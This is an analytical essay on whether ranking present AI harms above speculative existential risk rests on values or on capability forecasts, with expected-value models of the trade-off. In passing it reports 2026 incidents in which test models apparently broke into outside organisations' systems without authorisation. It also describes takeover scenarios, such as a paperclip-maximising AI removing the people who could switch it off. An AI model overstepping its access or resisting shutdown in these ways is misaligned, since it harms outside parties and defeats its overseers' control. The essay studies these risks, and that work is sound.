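# Present AI harms, speculative future harms and capability: can the value judgement be separated from the empirical question?

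## The claim, and the two kinds of disagreement inside it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause harm by producing biased decisions, helping fraudsters and making surveillance cheaper. Many researchers also worry that far more capable systems might escape human control and cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, a danger usually called existential risk. Attention, money and legislative time are scarce, so people argue about which harms to address first. A common answer is that present harms should come before speculative future ones. This contrast conflates how soon a harm comes, how certain and how extreme it is, and how capable the AI behind it is.

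The editors of *Nature* gave this answer bluntly in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It closed with "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and a call for serious discussion of actual risks. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes these lines and objects that nobody had the evidence to dismiss so large a danger. Six weeks before the editorial, two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), had asked readers in *No need to wait for the future* to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Their comment, as it appears on the site of the Oxford Internet Institute, where both work, also charges that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet".

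The dispute is older than these texts, but it sharpened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Within days of its publication, other researchers replied that the letter drew attention away from harms the industry was already causing.

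Taken literally, the *Nature* title goes further than ranking present harms first, since a person can do that and still want somebody to talk about future harms. Similarly, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking the doomsday risk seriously is no reason to keep quiet about present harms.

### Four routes to one conclusion

The editors' case for putting present harms first rested partly on the effects of doomsday talk. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) quotes their complaint that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. Even without that argument about distraction, at least four people could sign the editorial without agreeing on much.

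One of them holds that people who are suffering now have the first claim on help. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the pause letter cited, took something like this line in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." (She also complained that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", so the moral point was not her only one.)

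Another signatory may have no view about whose suffering counts for more, and simply not expect very capable AI any time soon. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport still argued this way in 2026, after agents run by OpenAI had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes of AI too capable for people to control: "We have no idea how to create such machines". He tells readers to expect "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the leading laboratories. He also grants that the near-future harms are less frightening than extinction would be, which suggests that his ranking depends on his forecast. A 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American expressed a similar doubt, using the phrase "the fantasy of all-powerful machines".

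Someone could also expect very capable AI within a few years but see no use in preparing for it, believing that nobody can now predict what it will do or influence the outcome. This position is easier to construct than to find in print. The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* contains a premise that could lead to it: an AI superior to people at every task would by definition be beyond human understanding, as human intelligence is beyond an ant's. Concluding from this that we can do nothing useful now would need a separate argument, because people sometimes restrain things they do not understand.

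The remaining route starts from the gravity of present harms. In the interview *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, Strickland asked the computer scientist about existential risk from superintelligent AI. Buolamwini answered that the "x-risk" that concerned her was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She mentioned lethal autonomous weapons and systems that kill people slowly by cutting them off from health care, housing and economic opportunity. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (Werdmuller, 2023) quotes her as describing existing systems as "more dangerous" than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". On this view, there is no trade of a small harm now against a huge one later, because someone killed by a faulty system has lost everything she could lose.

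### Value judgements, empirical claims and priorities

These four positions involve two kinds of claim. A value judgement (also called a normative or evaluative claim) is about what is good, owed or more important, such as "People suffering now should be helped first." An empirical claim is about how the world is, was or will be, and evidence can support or undermine it. "Automated systems have denied people housing" is an empirical claim, and so is a forecast, even though nobody can check it yet.

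The empirical claims that matter most in this dispute are capability claims, which are about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by some date. For example, Newport denies that anyone knows how to build superintelligent machines. This is a capability claim about the present, and it supports his forecast about the coming years.

A priority is different again. It is a ranking of problems by how much attention, money or law each should get next. "Present harms come first" is a priority, and the four signatories share it while giving different grounds:

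| Ground for putting present harms first | Kind of claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| People suffering now have the stronger claim to help | Value judgement | A moral argument that later victims have an equal claim |
| Very capable AI will not arrive soon | Capability claim | Evidence of fast progress towards such systems |
| Nobody can usefully predict or influence what such AI would do | Empirical claim about forecasting and control | Good forecasts, or early work that reduces the danger |
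| Today's harms are as grave as any to come | Both kinds | A different count of the harms, or a different view of what makes a harm grave |

Suppose convincing evidence arrived next month that uncontrollable AI was five years away. Someone who ranked present harms first because they expected slow progress would lose their reason for the ranking, while someone who gives priority to present suffering could accept the evidence and keep theirs. A reader commenting on Newport's essay pointed to how quickly AI models had improved during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language. That reply is relevant to Newport's argument, whether or not it succeeds, but it would be irrelevant to Mitchell's remark about privilege.

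Bristow and colleagues find both kinds of disagreement between the two groups that the press usually calls "AI ethics" and "AI safety". They regard the probability of out-of-control AI as arguably one of the root differences. The safety side generally thinks that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while the ethics side thinks this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. They write that the groups also differ in values, independently of that question. They describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving special weight to equality or to the worst off. Bristow and colleagues stress that these are stereotypes, and many individuals fit neither.

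In actual texts, the two kinds of claim appear together. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell wrote the best-known reply to the pause letter, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They make a value judgement when they write that the people most affected by AI, including gig workers, artists and the workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs, should have a say. They make a capability claim when they object to language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems". They also warn that talk of utopia or apocalypse distracts people, which is an empirical claim about the effects of such talk. A reader cannot tell from the reply how much of the ranking would still hold if the capability claim were false.

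The pause letter also combines an empirical claim with a value judgement. The empirical claim is that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose "profound risks". The judgement, about how much caution people are owed, is that developers should have to justify their confidence more thoroughly as the potential effects grow. The letter and the reply to it also overlapped in subject. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and they named the spread of synthetic media as one. Yet the signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and had called for watermarks to identify synthetic content. Gebru and her co-authors endorsed that recommendation, but disagreed sharply with the signatories about why AI was dangerous.

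### From "is" to "ought"

The idea that facts and evaluations are different in kind has a long history, and two authors matter most for this dispute. David Hume raised the point in a paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He observed that in every system of morality he had read, the author begins with statements about what is the case and then makes an "imperceptible" change to statements about what ought to be. Hume thought this change mattered a great deal. An "ought" expresses a new relation, so the author owes the reader an explanation of how it could follow from premises that contain no such relation. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, gives the familiar modern version of the claim, which is that you cannot deduce an "ought" from an "is".

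Here is an argument of the kind Hume had in mind, with the subject changed:

1. AI systems now in use wrongly identify people as criminal suspects.
2. No AI system will be able to escape human control before 2050.
3. So governments should deal with wrongful identification first.

Someone could accept both premises and still consistently reject the conclusion. She might think that a catastrophe in 2060 deserves the first share of today's budget. The conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that governments should deal with harms in the order in which they will occur, and no measurement of AI systems could establish that premise. The opposite argument has the same gap. "Superintelligent AI will probably arrive by 2035 and may kill everyone" does not by itself imply "governments should work on it first". The missing premise is that a chance of everyone's death outweighs the certain suffering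 of some, which is also a value judgement, even if it may seem too obvious to state.

Hume himself went further and placed vice in the disapproval felt by whoever contemplates an act. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he writes, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no further fact that is its vice. One can accept the gap between "is" and "ought" without accepting this stronger view. A value judgement may still be reasonable or unreasonable, and people can argue about it, test it against cases and change their minds, so calling a claim a value judgement is not a reason to dismiss it.

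Hume's point is about inference. The German sociologist Max Weber turned a similar distinction into a rule of conduct for scholars. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he demands that investigators keep "unconditionally separate" the establishment of facts and their own evaluation of those facts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For example, he writes that the direction in which a situation will probably develop is a different problem from whether one should try to influence its development. The same distinction applies closely to the AI dispute, where it separates the question of where AI is heading from the question of what anyone should do about it.

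Weber's demand is narrower than people often assume. He accepted that scholars have values and may bring them into public life. An author could even state a fact and an evaluation in the same sentence, provided that readers were not misled about which was which. He conceded that the distinction is difficult to draw in practice. He also saw two ways of breaking the rule while appearing to keep it, and both occur in arguments about AI. One is to "let the facts speak for themselves" while using the selection of facts to persuade, as a bare list of wrongful arrests or a bare chart of rising test scores can do. The other is to present a compromise as the scientific position. Weber insists that a "middle way" between two evaluations is no more demonstrable than either extreme, so the proposal to split a research budget evenly between present and future harms is as much a value judgement as the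 proposals it replaces.

Weber wanted to separate facts from evaluations partly so that people in a dispute could discover which evaluations "really and not merely allegedly" divide them. Sometimes they will find that no further evidence could bring them to agree, which he thought was useful to know.

### Three senses of "separate"

Whether the value judgement in "present harms first" can be separated from the empirical question depends on what "separate" means. The word has at least three senses here, and the answer may differ between them.

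Two claims are logically separate if neither entails the other. One can test this by affirming one, denying the other and looking for a contradiction. Can someone consistently hold that people suffering now come first and that uncontrollable AI is five years away? Can someone consistently hold that later victims have an equal claim and that no such AI will exist this century? Hume's argument addresses only whether facts can entail evaluations, so one must also ask whether an evaluation could entail a forecast. The test also assumes that people can state the forecast in non-evaluative words, and it is not obvious that words like "harm" or "capable" qualify.

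In the practical sense, the two questions are separate if one can decide which problem to prioritise after settling only one of them. An official dividing a budget needs to know whether she must answer both before she can act, and she can't learn that from their logical independence. To find out, she could hold her values fixed and check whether the same problem stays at the top of her list under every forecast she can't rule out. Then she could fix the forecast and vary the values.

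In the psychological sense, the value judgement and the empirical claim are separate if people form their views on them independently. Surveys and experiments could test whether someone's view of what is owed to future generations helps to predict when she expects very capable AI, and whether changing her mind about one changes her view of the other. Bristow and colleagues have the impression that views on many such issues may correlate with the divide between the camps, but that many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. This impression comes from reading the debate and does not measure how strong the connection is.

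To take an example from outside AI, a parent may believe both that smacking children is wrong and that it does not work, but neither belief entails the other. If she thinks smacking is wrong whatever its effects, she can decide against it without reading any studies, whereas a parent who would permit it if it worked has to look at the evidence first. The two beliefs may still often be held together, if people who disapprove of smacking are quicker to believe studies that find it ineffective.

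## What "near-term", "long-term" and "speculative" mean

Readers need to know which AI harms someone is ranking before they can tell whether the ranking rests on a value judgement or a forecast. People usually divide the harms into "near-term" and "long-term" and often call the long-term ones "speculative". These labels make it difficult to tell which harms someone means, because each has several meanings and an argument can switch from one meaning to another.

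### Four dimensions in one contrast

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers on AI and society used the first two labels, and found little consistency. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today". It defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. These definitions leave no place for a problem that today's systems will cause in forty years. Prunkl and Whittlestone pull apart four dimensions that the labels run together:

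| Dimension | Near end | Far end | An issue that the labels misplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems | Today's lending software entrenches inequality for generations (near on capabilities, far on impacts) |
| Impacts | Effects on society now or very soon | Effects much further into the future | A far more advanced system arrives in two years and throws people out of work within months (near on impacts, far on capabilities) |
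| Certainty | Effects that people understand fairly well | Uncertain effects | Data-hungry applications already in use slowly change what people regard as private (near on capabilities, far on certainty) |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Only very large harms | Criminals use existing AI to help black out a country (near on capabilities, far on extremity) |

The inequality and privacy cases adapt questions that Prunkl and Whittlestone raise. They worry that researchers neglect such cases because "long-term" has come to suggest superintelligence.

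All four dimensions are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent. Studying very large harms usually means accepting more uncertainty, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a major source of the division between the two camps. They also point out that only capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for choosing a topic. So somebody who says "I work on near-term issues" may be referring to a date or giving a reason for their choice, such as that the problems are ones we understand.

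Confusing the two can lead people to argue about the wrong question. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed it was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about when superhuman AI would arrive than about whether it was important, and possible, to work on the danger now, which the survey could not have settled.

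"Present harms first" has the same ambiguity. Suppose a city council adopts it as a rule for research spending. The council could fund a study of how its current tenant-screening software will affect neighbourhoods in 2060 if the rule is about capabilities, but not if it is about impacts. A present harm in the strict sense is one that systems in use already cause. It is near-term in both capabilities and impacts, and may be large or small.

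### Existential risk without superintelligence

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that only one kind of existential risk belongs at the far end of every dimension. In this familiar picture, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or irreparably damages humanity's prospects. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes resources and removes the people who might switch it off.

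Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions caused by many AI systems build up and interact. They wear down the institutions and infrastructure that would normally absorb a shock. Eventually, a triggering event that society might once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to break into, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has destroyed close to 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable markets, riots follow, people disbelieve their governments, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No machine in the story is superintelligent, and none of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation by itself.

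She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that a collapse could spread worldwide, but it is weaker evidence that the collapse would be permanent, since societies largely recovered from it. She also considers the objection that the process is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should build monitoring systems and simulations. She does not estimate how likely either kind of catastrophe is.

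Even if it is only a possibility, the accumulative hypothesis complicates the usual division between people who prioritize present harms and people who worry about existential risk. Newport's belief that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines counts against the decisive hypothesis but not the accumulative one. When Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious", he assumed that harms such as manipulation and surveillance would not grow into an existential threat. If Kasirzadeh is right, someone could put present harms first because she fears for humanity's survival.

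### Five things "speculative" can mean

Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, notes that English speakers of the late 1500s used "speculate" simply for contemplating or theorising, whereas people now mostly use it to disparage an idea. Someone who calls a future harm speculative may mean any of these things:

- It is improbable.
- Nobody has yet observed it.
- Nobody can give it a reliable probability.
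- The case for it rests on a long chain of reasoning.
- It depends on technology that does not exist.

"Speculative" can mean improbable, not yet observed, or dependent on a long chain of reasoning, and an outcome can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but anyone can calculate the odds and people have seen tickets win. Nobody had observed a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition before the first one happened, but it was not improbable. A long chain of reasoning can also have a fairly likely conclusion. If an argument has five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten steps at 80% each, it is about 11%. These figures cover only one route to the outcome, and other routes add to the total probability.

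People who call a harm "speculative" often also mean that it does not deserve attention, which is a value judgement. The descriptions "not yet observed" and "dependent on technology that does not exist" do not imply that judgement, because one can check both without knowing what anybody cares about. The number of steps in a chain of reasoning is nearly as neutral, though people may disagree about how to count them.

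"Improbable" and "without a reliable probability" are less innocent. As a report that the chance is one in a thousand, "improbable" is descriptive. But people also use it to mean "too improbable to bother with", and this depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic, whereas the same chance of a crash would ground an airline. "Reliable" has the same double use, because a probability can be reliable enough for one decision and too shaky for another. (Whether governments should act on shaky probabilities at all is a separate question about standards of evidence.)

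Arguments go wrong when they prove one of these meanings and then rely on another. For example:

1. No AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so the danger is speculative.
2. Speculative dangers do not deserve public money.
3. So this danger does not deserve public money.

In the first line, "speculative" means "not yet observed". If it means the same in the second line, the argument is valid but the second line is hard to believe. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, yet few people think governments should spend nothing on preventing one. The second line is more plausible if "speculative" means "extremely improbable", but the first line does not establish that.

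The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued similarly in a remark quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone. He said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how we could "productively worry" about that now, when nobody has set foot there. He concludes that no useful work on the problem is possible because the problem does not exist yet. That follows only if people can't usefully prepare for a problem before it exists. This isn't true in general, since architects put fire exits into buildings before anyone moves in, but it may be true of advanced AI.

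The term "science fiction" causes the same trouble. A forum post, *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, responds to complaints like Mittelstadt and Wachter's by noting that present harms were once fiction too. In a 1958 story, a machine's drawing wins an art competition, about 64 years before an AI-generated image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In another story from the same year, a man is arrested for a murder that a computer predicts.

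A commenter replied that nobody makes the argument the post attacks, that a danger can't be real because somebody wrote a story about it. According to the commenter, critics mean that there is no clear sign of the danger, that no path leads to it through well-understood phenomena, and that other things found only in fiction would have to become real first. The commenter's version is better because evidence could confirm or refute its specific claims. The post's examples are only limited evidence against it, since faster-than-light travel also appeared in stories and is no closer to being real.

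### The quarrel over speculative ethics

Philosophers had already argued about these questions, mostly over nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) described what he called the "if and then" syndrome. A writer begins with a merely possible technology ("if we could stop ageing") and moves to a consequence that demands immediate attention ("then opposing this research is like letting people die"). By the second half of the sentence, the writer has dropped the "if" and is treating an imagined future as a reason to act now.

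One of Nordmann's examples is an extrapolation about brain-computer interfaces. Around 2006, paralysed patients could use one to spell out words at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, such devices might match the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objects that readers treat "if present trends continue" as a virtual assurance. Another example, closer to the AI dispute, is Bostrom's 2006 claim that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accuses Bostrom of reasoning from uncertainty to equal probability. That seems unfair to the passage as Nordmann quotes it, since one can call two opposite assumptions unwarranted without thinking them equally likely.

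Nordmann's practical complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, and that people squander it on incredible futures while real developments go unexamined. He mentions deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods while ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts. He accepts some concern for the future, as with global warming. There, he says, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and only then looked for remedies.

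Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal a year later that the question of speculation was a distraction. She thought ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not the most current or most likely issue. In a passage that Hansson quotes, she argues that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them has the best net benefits. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, would destroy the Earth.

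Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this kind of defence overlooks opportunity costs, since time spent on thought-reading implants is taken from something that may matter more. They asked for "reality checks" on predictions and for ways of holding people to account for their promises. Their reply moves some way towards Roache's position. An opportunity cost is a loss of something valuable, so both sides now agree that attention should go where it does most good. Their remaining disagreement is largely empirical and concerns how plausible the predictions are and how much early reflection achieves. They might also disagree about how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

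Hansson adds a reason to be wary of Roache's argument, which he calls a "mere possibility argument", one that draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action may lead to some result. Sometimes this is good reasoning. If a visitor to a weapons factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough for him to stop. But people can construct endless arguments of this kind, including for opposite conclusions. For example, any new medicine might have unforeseen lethal effects, but banning new medicines might also cause deaths. The few possibilities that get public attention may simply be those with the most passionate advocates.

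Hansson proposes asking whether anyone has a plausible mechanism and whether the evidence supports it. The collider fear fails this test because particles of equal or higher energy constantly strike the Earth from space. The 1969 alarm over "polywater", a supposed form of water that would turn all the normal water on the planet into more of itself, also fails, because chemists soon showed that polywater did not exist.

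His test gives different results for different arguments about AI. Someone who says only that AI might kill everyone, so we must stop building it, is offering a mere possibility. If they also describe how a system could come to resist correction, and point to experiments, they are offering a mechanism that others can examine and may reject.

How much detail a speculation needs also depends on its use. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, imagines a perfectly safe pill that cures tiredness and asks whether surgeons should have to take it. Thinking about the pill can teach us something about professional duties, but a medical college can't use it to decide what to say about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. In her view, the more one has to guess about a technology, the less one should recommend in practice. This applies most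 strongly to detailed rules for future AI, because recommending that we find out more about it or keep options open requires fewer guesses.

### The technological horizon

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, tries to say how far ahead such guesses can responsibly go. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he defines the technological horizon as the boundary of the possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from what we know now about AI systems and the society that will use them. The imagined systems should be plausible extensions of existing ones, and society should stay roughly as it is, since otherwise a forecaster has to invent a society as well as the technology.

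Within the horizon, Lazar recommends assuming that systems gain a certain capability and asking what dangers and opportunities would follow, rather than predicting how things will turn out overall. His main example is AI agents that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. If they arrive in an economy that a few large platform companies already dominate, they will probably tend to concentrate power further. This reasoning treats their arrival as an assumption and does not depend on how likely it is, so Nordmann's complaint does not apply.

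Lazar also argues that today's concern about biased algorithms began as a concern about the future. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with keeping the actual harm smaller than readers of their work might have feared. He doesn't measure what would have happened without the warnings. Still, if he is even partly right, the best-known work on present harms began before those harms had fully developed.

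Lazar also criticises much of the writing on existential risk. He says some writers claim to know what superintelligent AI will do without knowing anything about the world it will enter. He thinks ethics beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, but he suspects that transformative AI falls within the horizon. By transformative AI he means AI that has unprecedented capabilities and rapidly changes nearly every part of society. He sees a non-trivial chance that it will arrive within a decade, and expects it to resemble current systems in design and to come from the companies now in the lead, which people can already influence. He accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

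The horizon measures what people can understand, not how much a harm matters or how probable it is. It also changes over time. In 2007 Nordmann could cite human-level AI as a clear example of an incredible future, while by 2025 Lazar thought it hard to place any upper bound on what current methods would achieve. Someone who called advanced AI speculative in both years may have made two quite different claims.

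### Which meanings the 2026 incidents removed

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models they were testing had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. One of these cases was the attack on Hugging Face, after which Newport called superintelligence a fairy tale. The incidents are at the near-term end of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions for capabilities and impacts, and they were far from extreme. People still cite them as evidence about long-term, extreme risks, usually under the heading "loss of control".

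That phrase covers at least two claims. The narrow one is that an AI system will do something to outsiders that nobody authorised. Before the summer, a sceptic could have called this speculative in several senses. It has now happened with existing technology, and believing it doesn't require a chain of reasoning. Calling it improbable would also be odd after disclosures by three companies within two months. The claim is still speculative in one sense, because a list of failures is not enough to estimate its probability reliably. An analyst would also need to know how many comparable tests ended without a break-in, and how well behaviour under test predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

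The wide claim is that people will permanently lose control of AI and that humanity will die out as a result. The incidents strengthen the case for one part of this claim, that capable systems will sometimes cross boundaries that people meant them to respect. They add no support for the other parts, which are that the systems would withstand attempts to stop them, obtain the means to do worldwide damage and go on until nobody was left. In the disclosed cases the developers learned what their models had done, which is far from permanent loss of control. How much the incidents should raise someone's estimate of extinction depends on which part they doubted. Someone who thought that models would never break into real systems has much more to revise than someone who doubted that any system could overpower a whole society.

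Human extinction also remains speculative in the sense that nobody has observed it, and nobody ever could, because no one would be left. Requiring observation first would therefore rule out every extinction risk in advance. The lack of a reliable probability is a more serious objection, and the incidents have done little to answer it.

Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ in whether they depend on technology that does not exist. A sudden takeover would still need systems far more capable than the ones that broke in, but a gradual collapse might not. Her account of gradual collapse builds on smaller disruptions, including break-ins by AI systems. Nobody has yet observed such disruptions reinforcing one another until a society could not recover, and the summer's incidents are not evidence that they would.

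## How a ranking of harms depends on both values and probabilities

An official dividing a budget needs to know how her values and forecasts combine into a decision. A very simple model is enough to work this out, although it leaves out several things that matter in a real budget.

### A threshold for the probability

Suppose the official can spend a single grant either on present harms, which would avert an amount of harm *a* for certain, or on preventing a future catastrophe, which would make the catastrophe slightly less likely. Let *H* be the size of the catastrophe, *p* its probability without the grant, and *r* the fraction of that probability that the grant removes. The second option averts *p* × *r* × *H* of harm on average.

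She also needs a moral weight, *w*, for each unit of that future harm relative to a unit of present harm. If *w* is 1, a death in the catastrophe counts the same as a death now. Someone who thinks we owe more to people who are already suffering would choose a lower number, and someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would choose a higher one. Present harms come first when

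*a* > *w* × *p* × *r* × *H*

Dividing both sides by *w* × *r* × *H* gives the threshold probability, above which the future catastrophe comes first:

*p\** = *a* / (*w* × *r* × *H*)

In an invented example, the grant would either save 1,000 lives now or remove one part in 100,000 of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. With *w* = 1, the threshold is 1,000 / (0.00001 × 8,000,000,000), or 1.25%.

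Two forecasters facing this decision might put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.12% and 20%. These were the median forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from a sceptical and a concerned group in a 2023 study. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarises the study. The table gives the weighted number of lives each forecaster expects prevention to save, for comparison with the 1,000 lives the grant would save now.

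| Moral weight *w* | Threshold *p\** | Forecaster at 0.12% | Forecaster at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 4.8, so present harms first | 800, so present harms first |
| 1 | 1.25% | 96, so present harms first | 16,000, so future harm first |
| 20 | 0.0625% | 1,920, so future harm first | 320,000, so future harm first |

In the middle row, the forecasters disagree about the grant only because they disagree about *p*. They disagree about *p* just as much in the other two rows, but there it makes no difference to what they would do. With these numbers, an official needs to know which forecaster is right to rank the two harms only if her *w* lies between 0.0625 and about 10.4. Likewise, if she were sure that the probability was 20%, she could ignore a moral dispute about whether *w* should be 1 or 20, but not one about whether it should be 1 or 0.05.

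So *w* and *p* are logically distinct, since anyone can combine any weight with any probability without contradiction. But whether either of them decides the ranking depends on the value of the other. Similarly, one sceptic in the 2023 study saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

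Besides the value judgement *w*, the threshold contains *a*, *r* and *H*, which are partly or wholly empirical. Two people with the same values and the same forecast can still disagree about which harm should come first, for example because one of them thinks the grant would do less to prevent a catastrophe. Even *a* has some moral content if the present harms are not deaths, because somebody has to decide how many wrongful arrests or refused mortgages are as bad as one death.

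### The same trade-off in economists' models

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a more elaborate model of this kind to work out what share of its income the United States should spend on lowering the risk. He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American government agencies use, and initially gives no weight to future generations. In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year.

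Jones's model also has a threshold below which the best amount to spend is zero. He puts it at roughly a third of 1% if the other baseline numbers stay the same. He then gives some weight to a future population the size of the present one, which has the same effect as tripling the value of the lives at stake and would lower the threshold to about 0.11%.

Because most of these numbers are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. With an extinction risk between 0% and 2%, the best spending level averaged 8.1% of national income, and about a third of the runs recommended spending nothing. Then he changed one assumption at a time. Giving weight to the future population raised the average to 18.4%. Giving it no weight but letting the risk go as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%. Either change more than doubled the average, so someone who saw only the increase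 could not tell whether Jones had changed the values or the forecast.

His results show that caring about existential risk does not require a high *w*. They don't show that extinction should come before the harms AI causes today, because in his model the money comes out of people's ordinary consumption. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend, as is commonly assumed, on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now. They propose a $400 billion programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Even with a low value for each life and a steep discount for the delay, they put the benefit at $517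 billion, counting only Americans alive today.

However, a programme can pass a cost-benefit test without ranking first. It passes if its benefits exceed its costs, but another programme, such as one against present harms, might pass by a wider margin.

### What the probability is made of

People who argue about *p* often talk as if it were a forecast of how capable AI will become. Capability is only one part of it. For a catastrophe caused by very capable AI, *p* is the product of three probabilities:

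- the probability that AI with the relevant capability exists by some date;
- the probability that, if it exists, it would cause the catastrophe unless somebody prevented it;
- the probability that, in that case, people fail to prevent it.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Shulman and Thornley cite, combines the last two. He gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within about a century and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, which makes 10% overall. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk further. They ask whether AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task will arrive, whether it will take over the most important decisions, whether its goals will be misaligned with human flourishing, and, if they are well aligned at first, whether it will fail to correct them when circumstances change. Either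 kind of failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so the overall probability is

arrival × takeover × [misaligned + (1 − misaligned) × uncorrected]

Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates of the separate parts, so they made up combinations to match different overall forecasts. Three of these are:

| Arrival | Takeover | Misaligned | Uncorrected | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
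| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

Someone who is certain that such AI is coming can reach nearly the same total as someone who gives it a 50% chance. Two people who both give it a 50% chance can reach totals that differ by a factor of almost two thousand.

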